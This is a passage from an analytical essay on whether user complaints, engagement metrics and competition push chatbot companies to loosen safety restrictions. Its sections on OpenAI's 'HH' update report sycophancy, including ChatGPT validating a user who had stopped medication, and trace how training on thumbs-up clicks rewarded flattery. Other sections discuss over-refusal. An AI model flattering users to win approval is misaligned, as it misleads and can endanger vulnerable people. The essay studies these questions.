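But a demand for warmth can amount to a demand for weaker safeguards. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotional conversations, on subjects ranging from grief to suicidal thoughts, and the team ran each conversation five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10.

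GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. For recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 and GPT-5-mini 9.20. The gap was much wider in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was less cautious about giving advice that the scoring scheme reserves for professionals.

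An automated judge may not detect what users felt they had lost, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models most campaigners were being asked to switch to. But if the results carry over, anyone who asked for GPT-4o back was also unintentionally asking for a model that more often failed to recognize a person in danger. A company that agreed would be weakening a safeguard that nobody had complained about.

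When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o, it rejected the main demand of its most visible user campaign, Keep4o. In the same announcement, it promised to loosen restrictions by addressing "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" and repeated its plan for a version of ChatGPT for adults. Complaints about restrictions may therefore have had more effect than the campaign's defeat suggests, although in January this was only a promise.

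### Replika's erotic roleplay

Replika, an AI companion app, is a closer parallel to a restriction because the company removed a function and left the rest of the product in place. Many users had romantic or sexual conversations with their companions, but in early February 2023 the companions stopped taking part in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to minors.

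Lai describes a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues in which users grieved the change as if their companion had died and accused the company of betrayal. In late March, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had signed up before 1 February could return to the earlier version, an option newer users did not have.

Loss aversion predicts this kind of compromise. The company restored the function for people who had lost it but not for those who had never had it. The compromise also has a simpler commercial explanation. Some of the older users had paid for a subscription that included the function, while newer users knew they were buying one without it.

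The compromise left the restriction in place for every new user. If older users gradually leave, a rule like this covers a growing share of customers without anyone losing access to a function they had. A company that wants to tighten its restrictions can avoid much of the backlash by exempting existing users, as long as it can tolerate the risk to them in the meantime. The exemption would be hard to justify if the function were dangerous mainly to the people most attached to it.

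Naito argues that users' attachment leaves companies and regulators only a limited time to change a system's behaviour easily. When developers added safety filters to the image generator Stable Diffusion, users complained about creative limits and worse performance but did not mourn, whereas users of Replika and GPT-4o did. Naito chose the cases and judged the level of attachment in each, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it. If the argument is right, the pressure against tightening restrictions is much stronger for companions than for tools, and it grows with time.

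### What vocal users want

People who complain about restrictions, rather than the loss of a model, mostly want them loosened. Around 11 March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's Gemini models, noticed that its filter had started erasing whole answers. Previously, the text already written stayed on the screen. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, novelists and role-players asked Google to undo the change, and one of them wanted the filter softer than before. Another reported that the filter had blocked a scene of a baby eating ice cream.

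Google replied in the same thread that AI Studio is not generally a platform for creative writing and that the filter seemed to be "working as intended", though it asked for recordings of the problem. Users supplied screenshots and then complained for weeks that nobody had answered. The thread had passed 300 replies by November 2026.

These users persisted but did not get what paying ChatGPT subscribers got in a day, because how much a complaint counts depends on who makes it and what they pay. Google meant AI Studio for developers who would go on to build products with Gemini, so it risked little by disappointing novelists. Heavy users can also be less profitable than light ones. Under a flat monthly subscription, someone who uses a chatbot all day pays the same as someone who uses it once a week, but costs far more to serve.

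Many requests for looser restrictions are also limited. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing* described asking the model for a romance in which the characters held hands and getting an explanation of the guidelines instead. A user in another thread, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, accepted the need for safeguards and asked for a more permissive mode for adults with a record of responsible use.

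Some complaints come from people trying to help victims. In May 2025, a developer named Darcy found that an update to Gemini blocked material about sexual violence even when he used the settings meant to allow it. According to Techzine, therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps to turn reports of such violence into formal documents. In this case, loosening the restriction would correct an over-refusal.

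Vocal users sometimes want a chatbot to be less accommodating. In April 2025, many objected to an update that made GPT-4o flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Such complaints are unusual because most users who get an overly permissive answer asked for it and are pleased with it. A user who asks for a dangerous diet plan and receives one is unlikely to report the chatbot. Flattery was different because it irritated some of the people who received it.

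## What engagement metrics reward and what they miss

Companies can measure what users do even when those users never complain. The third premise in the case for asymmetry is that companies judge changes to a chatbot by engagement metrics, such as daily return rates and thumbs-up clicks, and that these metrics improve when a restriction is removed. If so, companies will tend to loosen restrictions even if nobody asks them to.

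### How OpenAI chooses an update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT begins with further training. The model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them. These signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

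OpenAI next runs offline tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality, using fixed sets of questions and no real users. Experienced staff also do a "vibe check", in which they talk to the model to catch problems that automated tests miss. Safety tests can block a launch, but in April 2025 these mostly covered malicious users trying to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

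The last step before launch is an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the company has also trained the model on thumbs-up clicks, the test is a poor check on that training, because a model trained to get clicks will probably get them in the test too.

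*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that the tracking was controversial and that some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI defends it by saying that people return to a chatbot because it is useful. That is often true, but someone who returns because the chatbot agrees with everything they say raises the return rate just as much.

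Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get into a locked phone that belonged to her late father. One version refuses and another explains. If she gets the refusal, she may click thumbs-down, abandon the conversation and try a different chatbot tomorrow, and each of these counts against the cautious version. If a thief asks the same question about a stolen phone and reacts the same way to a refusal, that also counts against the cautious version. The data include nothing about the phone's owner.

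### The version called HH

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

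OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. According to both accounts, OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results from offline and A/B tests, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its most vocal users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT congratulating a user for speaking the truth after the user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about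 a day.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman admitted had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the flattery that users had found ridiculous but left a milder form in place.

It isn't clear whether the A/B test was wrong about the average user. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days before it acted, but its account gives no return rates for those days. Most people may have liked HH as much as the testers did, and a vocal minority may have embarrassed the company into withdrawing it. Or perhaps flattery pleases people at first and annoys them after a few days, which a short test would miss.

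HH is good evidence that engagement metrics strongly influenced OpenAI, since it launched the update despite the doubts of the staff whose job was to judge tone. It is weaker evidence about restrictions, because OpenAI did not launch HH to reduce refusals and few users ask to be flattered. But the update did weaken a trained limit. The Model Spec includes an instruction not to be sycophantic, and HH validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

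### How thumbs-up clicks changed the training

OpenAI's early explanation was that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The main training signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. A click-based signal gives the honest answer 5 points and the flattering one 9. If clicks make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The main signal favours honesty equally in both cases, but training pushes the model towards flattery once clicks count for more than a third of the total.

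OpenAI has good reason to use these clicks, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also didn't blame the clicks alone. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

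Training on clicks could weaken refusals in the same way. The thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone has as much reason to click thumbs-down as the grieving daughter, so the clicks count against both refusals. Whether the model then refuses less depends on how much weight the company gives its safety signals.

### How users react to refusals

People rate refusals poorly when they can see an alternative. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these contests. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, with the rest split between losses and ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the other model answered normally. Refusals because the model was unable to answer, for example because it had no access to live gold prices,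 won 16% of the time.

After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of their answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, so these differences probably don't arise only because weaker models refuse more or because refusals are short. The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal. Answers that raised an ethical concern but then helped anyway won 27% of their contests against ordinary answers, which suggests that users mind not getting an answer much more than being lectured.

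Arena voters see two answers, whereas a ChatGPT user who gets a refusal usually has nothing to compare it with. Arena votes may therefore exaggerate how much refusals bother people in normal use. But they closely resemble the side-by-side comparisons OpenAI uses to judge its updates.

Users also seem to dislike justified refusals about as much as unjustified ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a series of questions to put to a chatbot, along with a harmless or harmful motive for each. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for ways to offend people. Participants preferred full answers, and the motive made almost no difference to their ratings. They were only playing a role, but someone with a real harmful motive would be unlikely to welcome a refusal more.

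Users' reactions depend heavily on how a chatbot declines. The team found that partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out the usable details and never openly refuses, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The team then tested six reward models, programs that score answers during training, and found that they undervalued partial compliance. A company that relied on such scores could therefore end up with more unpopular refusals than its safety rules require.

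People can be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with an admission of ignorance. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people read and rate a chatbot's responses to 18 questions. Some responses were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw either two or four refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate, but still found them more satisfying than refusals.

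When the chatbot refused twice without explanation, participants rated the refusals 1.23 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the average to 1.91. With four refusals, the same kind of explanation raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusing some questions also didn't make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, and Pasch's results suggest that people would have liked refusals on ethical grounds even less.

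Ratings don't show whether people leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations to measure this. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer an almost identical one another time. Kireyev compared what users did next in such cases. Simply comparing all refused and answered requests can exaggerate the effect of refusals, because people who make risky requests tend to have shorter conversations anyway. For one model, the simple comparison suggested that refusals made users 21 percentage points less likely to send another message. After adjustment, the difference was 3 points and could have been chance.

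Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drop was about 10 points for the January 2024 version. The effect also depended on the users, since refusals by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample of riskier requests.

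A refusal can even make a chatbot look more engaging. In one of the six unclear cases, GPT-3.5 users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, and 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the request. A company that counted messages would record this frustration as use. The logs come from research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and they cover only individual conversations, so they don't show whether a user who gave up on one question came back later.

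Together these studies support the claim that refusals lower approval ratings, but the evidence that refusals reduce use is more mixed. Companies could find out by testing a looser refusal policy, but they would have to answer risky requests they would otherwise decline, which Kireyev gives as one reason such tests are hard to run.

### How users react to flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half were randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified, and the rest were assigned one that treated it as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, and trusted it 8 to 9% more.

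The advice left the same people about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, even as their approval rose. Cheng and colleagues added another experiment when they published the work in *Science* in 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In that experiment, the advice's effect on participants' judgment did not differ significantly whether they were told it came from a person or from an AI.

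The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may have been reacting against harshness rather than in favour of flattery. A balanced chatbot might have lost by less. Participants also reported only what they intended to do after one conversation. HH provides some evidence of actual behaviour, because the people who tried it did come back more often.

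### How many users a test needs

An A/B test can detect a small rise in daily use and still miss a serious harm, because far fewer people suffer the harm. The number of users a test needs depends on its significance level and its power, which are conventionally set at 5% and 80%. At those settings, the test will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time if the two versions are equally good, and will detect a difference of the expected size 80% of the time if one exists.

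If the two versions produce an outcome in proportions p₁ and p₂ of users, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where the first number comes from the significance level and the second from the power.

| Change to be detected | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Daily return rises from 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |
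| A sign present in 0.07% of users becomes 10% more common | 2.4 million |
| A harm doubles from one to two per million users | 23.5 million |

Suppose a company runs the first test with 157,000 people in each group, and the new version doubles the rate of a harm that normally affects one user in a million. The company should expect about half a case across both groups, so probably nobody in the test will suffer it. If the company then released the new version to 500 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, about 500 more of them would be harmed than with the old version.

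To detect the doubling, the company would need 47 million people across two groups, nearly a tenth of ChatGPT's users at the time. It would see about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, assuming it could find every case. Half of these people would be using the more harmful version during the test.

The 0.07% in the table is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder noted that this was about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and that 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence. It called these figures rough and noted that the groups overlap.

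These figures are not estimates of how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of the people counted would have had symptoms anyway. An A/B test can separate those cases from harm ChatGPT caused. Randomly assigned groups should start with about the same share of people in distress, so a clear difference later would suggest that the version they used caused it.

Signs of psychosis are rare, so such a test would need many users, but it is possible. Two groups of 2.4 million would together have been about 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The company would need larger groups if it often mistook ordinary conversations for signs of psychosis. If half its detections were false alarms, each group would need about 4.6 million people. Even the smaller test of 157,000 people per group would probably have detected a rise of about 40%.

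But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress. The company missed one-in-a-million harms because they are rare, but it missed changes in the signs of psychosis or mania because it didn't measure them. More users would make the rare harms easier to detect, but wouldn't reveal changes the company wasn't measuring.

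The benefit of loosening restrictions can be hard to detect too. Suppose 3% of conversations include a refusal, and each refusal makes the user 10 points less likely to continue. Removing every refusal would raise the share of users who continue by only 0.3 points. If about half of users normally continue, the company would need roughly 440,000 people in each group to detect the change. OpenAI could easily run that test, but a start-up with 50,000 users could not. This part of the case for asymmetry therefore applies mainly to large companies, though it can also apply to start-ups that rely on thumbs-up clicks or side-by-side votes, where refusals do much worse.

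### Whether users eventually leave

One reply to the premise is that a company has to keep its users for years. People may enjoy flattery for a week and then stop trusting the chatbot, so a company that measured long-term retention would have a reason to avoid flattering them. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

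The reaction to HH partly supports this, since some users turned against it within days. But other evidence suggests that people can keep using a chatbot that is bad for them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 adults in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, through interviews and, for some, a four-week diary. Participants worried about becoming dependent and about hearing only their own side of a story. Many carried on anyway, often because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends. The study included only people who already used a chatbot every week, so it missed anyone who had quit in disgust, but it still shows that continued use isn't proof of satisfaction.

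In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, a company that judged its product by retention would count these users as successes.

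A company can also decide in advance to overrule its metrics. After HH, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify the promised changes. The public might not know if OpenAI has since blocked an update for this reason.

OpenAI's later releases are better evidence. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, and a Stanford team found it better at detecting mental health problems. By October 2025 OpenAI estimated, partly from behaviour in real conversations, that undesirable answers on a range of mental health subjects had fallen by 65% to 80%. Some users found the new model cold, so the company had accepted some loss of appeal for the sake of safety. But that month Turley told staff that the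 safer model was not connecting with users and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Some safeguards may not lower the metrics. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, focusing on self-harm and harm to others. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. Most users never have the conversations these safeguards are meant for, so they have no reason to rate the chatbot lower. Restrictions that interrupt ordinary requests lower the metrics most, and a company may lose very little by adding one that applies only to rare dangerous conversations.

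## Rival chatbots and the ease of switching

The fourth premise in the case for asymmetry is that people who dislike a restriction can easily switch to a chatbot without it, so the stricter company loses customers to the looser one. A company's metrics show when a user stops coming back, but not where the user went.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond. Exit means leaving, usually for a competitor, and voice means complaining in the hope that the product will improve. The Keep4o campaign was an example of voice, and users who cancelled their subscriptions chose exit. Each can strengthen the other, because a company has more reason to listen to a customer who might leave.

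Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a job reference in the name of an applicant's former boss. The applicant can switch to a less restrictive chatbot and have the letter a minute later. The former boss may not use any chatbot, and if she does, cancelling her subscription won't stop the letter. Switching therefore helps the person the restriction frustrates but not the person it protects. However, when a restriction protects the user or the user's child, the user has a reason to look for a stricter chatbot.

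Easy switching also reduces what a restriction achieves. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot for fake references, and 800 of them get one elsewhere after it refuses. The restriction then prevents 200 fake references instead of 1,000, and the company risks losing up to 800 customers. That makes the restriction harder for an employee to defend. But the people who go elsewhere are probably the determined ones. A restriction can still protect someone who acts on impulse, such as a teenager in a crisis who wouldn't look for a second chatbot.

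Hirschman also noticed that exit can silence complaints. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, and he suggested that this was partly because the customers who would have complained most had already left. If the users who most resent refusals leave ChatGPT, OpenAI loses their complaints and thumbs-down clicks along with their money, and its next A/B test will include fewer people who mind being refused. Heavy users who leave can no longer press for looser restrictions from inside the product, so the second and fourth premises partly work against each other.

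### What it takes to switch

For a casual user, switching takes a few minutes and costs nothing, because the main chatbots all have free versions. Someone can also keep paying for ChatGPT and use another chatbot only for the requests ChatGPT declines, in which case OpenAI loses a few conversations but no revenue.

A long-standing user who switches chatbots mainly stands to lose the information the old one has stored about them. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered a way to transfer it. The user pastes a ready-made request into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored, and then pastes the list into the new one. This can carry over details such as a nut allergy or the names of the user's children, but not the old model's manner, which many Keep4o campaigners wanted back.

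Some rivals have also advertised fewer limits. When Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. People with a powerful enough computer can also download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without any company's filter. They can retrain it to refuse less, and the developer cannot add restrictions to their copy afterwards. This takes some skill, and the models that fit on an ordinary laptop are much weaker than the leading chatbots.

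Businesses find it harder to switch models, since they have built and tested software around a particular one, but some have strong reasons to. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether the companion app Replika, which ran on the company's model, was too risky for emotionally vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika's companions continued to engage in erotic roleplay until 2023, so OpenAI's restriction had kept its own model out of these conversations but had not ended them.

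The same tools would let a worried parent move to a stricter chatbot just as quickly. Easy switching makes customers' preferences matter more to a company, but it doesn't determine what those preferences are.

### Whether refusals make people leave

There is little direct evidence that users switch to rival chatbots because of restrictions. Kireyev's logs don't follow users beyond a single conversation, so they can't show whether anyone switched. The cancellations announced in August 2025 followed the replacement of GPT-4o rather than a new restriction, and few Keep4o posts discussed alternatives to ChatGPT.

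Even a real effect could be hard to see. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million subscribers, 2% of them meet a refusal they resent in a given month, and one in fifty of those cancels because of it. The company would lose 8,000 subscribers a month, or 0.04% of the total. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month for any reason, refusals would account for fewer than one cancellation in a hundred. But at $20 a month per subscriber, a year of such losses would reduce monthly revenue by about $1.9 million, enough for someone in the company to care about.

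A company could measure this by extending Kireyev's comparison of near-identical requests to count cancellations over the next few months instead of follow-up messages. Only the company has the data, and it has little reason to publish the results.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley told OpenAI staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack channels, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

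Turley's message links rivalry, safety and growth more directly than any usage policy does. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that he asked anyone to remove a safeguard, and the company could have pursued its goal of 5% more daily users with faster answers or a warmer tone. That same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and would soon allow erotic conversations with adults. He justified this by saying OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and did not cite rivals as a reason.

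Altman raised a second alarm on 1 December, when he declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) describes a memo setting out plans to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to broaden the range of questions it can answer. The last aim could equally mean fewer refusals or better answers to questions the chatbot used to get wrong. To free up staff, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health care and shopping.

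Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier, and it had beaten its competitors on several tests of mathematics and programming. Gemini had about 650 million monthly users by then, over 40% more than in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Altman's priorities look like a response to a rival's improvement, and nothing suggests he thought people were leaving for a chatbot that refused less. If so, OpenAI was under strong competitive pressure, but little of that pressure concerned restrictions.

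### When competition makes products less safe

Companies normally have selfish reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and courts award damages to people who get hurt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why these reasons may be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is. Much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and some of it, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, is too diffuse to blame on any one company.

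Competition can make matters worse if the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage, because every month of testing gives rivals a chance to release first. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, acknowledge that this advantage may not exist, since a company that comes second can learn from the first one's research and mistakes.

Their argument is about the speed of development, but a similar one applies to restrictions. Suppose two equally popular chatbots refuse the same requests. If only one company loosens its restrictions, it wins $3 million a month in business from the other and pays $1 million a month in damages and other costs. If both loosen, no customers move and each still pays the $1 million.

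| | The rival stays strict | The rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **The company stays strict** | No change | Loses $3 million |
| **The company loosens** | Gains $2 million | Loses $1 million |

The company is $2 million better off if it loosens its restrictions, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both loosen, and each ends up $1 million a month worse off than if both had stayed strict. This is a collective action problem like the ones Olson described, except that here the companies are the group that fails to act together.

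The result depends on how much of the harm the companies pay for. If loosening cost each of them $4 million a month instead of $1 million, neither would do it. Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies don't compete by skipping safety tests, even though they also benefit from reaching the market early. Regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

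Outcomes that companies dislike can still be good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which the companies lose money and their customers benefit. If most of the requests the two chatbots had been refusing were harmless, competition would have helped their users. The table leaves out the users' gains and any harm to bystanders, so it can't show whether loosening the restrictions was a mistake.

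### Why another model finds that competition helps

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The provider can reduce such accidents by training the AI on more safety data, and each agency can add its own training.

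Each agency keeps adding data until the effective amount behind its chatbot, including the provider's share, reaches the following level (unless the provider has already gone beyond it):

k = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the part of the accident cost that training can remove, β is how quickly accidents fall as the data grow, and λ is the price of a unit of data. A is how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise. Competition affects the agency's decision through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others, and it ignores the fact that part of its gain is their loss. A cartel that ran all the agencies would count that loss, and would therefore use a smaller A. The agency's A exceeds the cartel's by a factor of

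(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are.

With four agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2. If β is 1, k grows with the square root of A, so each chatbot has about 1.4 times as much safety data as the cartel would choose. In this sense, Tsoy finds that competition raises investment in safety.

But the cartel's choice is a low standard, because it ignores what customers gain from cheaper and better service. With the same numbers, the competing agencies still use about 6% less data than would be best for firms and customers together, even before counting harm to customers from accidents. More competition can also reduce safety. Each agency in a market of four uses about an eighth less data than in a market of two, because it sells less and has less profit to protect.

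Tsoy differs from Askell and colleagues mainly in assuming that the firm deploying a chatbot pays for its accidents. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Askell and colleagues are worried about harms that the company doesn't pay for. The two results are compatible, since the agencies in Tsoy's model resemble the companies in the earlier example that would have to pay $4 million.

Tsoy makes another assumption that matters even more for restrictions, which is that safety training never makes the AI less useful because it only brings the system closer to the best balance of safety and usefulness. An agency's customers therefore have no reason to leave over it. The fourth premise is about restrictions that do make a chatbot less useful to someone, and the model doesn't include any such restrictions.

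Tsoy's main result also concerns competition among the firms that buy AI, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini compete as providers. A single provider may invest too little in safety training because it recovers only part of the firms' benefit in fees. In an appendix, Tsoy suggests that adding rival providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone spends on safety. This holds only if switching is difficult enough for providers to make a profit. A firm that adopted a downloadable model instead would generally have less safety training behind its product, because it would not benefit from the provider's extra work.

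Companies can underinvest in safety even without rivals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model an AI provider and a specialist firm that adapts the provider's AI and shares the revenue. Each may spend less on safety and leave the other to pay for it, although both could earn more if both were required to spend more.

### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

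OpenAI and Anthropic both address competitors in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will handle the most severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. These frameworks govern some of the filters that ordinary users run into, though they don't cover torture scenes in novels.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

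The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. Once one company offers help with a weapon, a second company that offers the same help adds less danger, because people can already get it. The promise to stay more protective is a firmer limit. If every company made and kept that promise, none could be the first to drop below the others. But a single company that did not make the promise could still draw the rest down to just above its own level.

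The clause may not last. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the announcement containing the clause. It concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release, so competition had not stopped OpenAI from tightening its restrictions. According to Constantin, the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A rival without it has a price advantage.

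Anthropic has no clause that allows it to lower a safeguard because a rival lacks one, but in February 2026 it dropped a pledge from its earlier policy for a related reason. The pledge was to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be sure the model was safe. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

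Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others went ahead, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to maintain or improve its existing filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Some of its further commitments depend on them:

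| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make that case | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
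| A rival is close behind or ahead, with weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" here roughly means able to replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the last row, any careful company faces a choice between doing things its own way and letting rivals do them theirs, because delay there does the most harm for the least protection.

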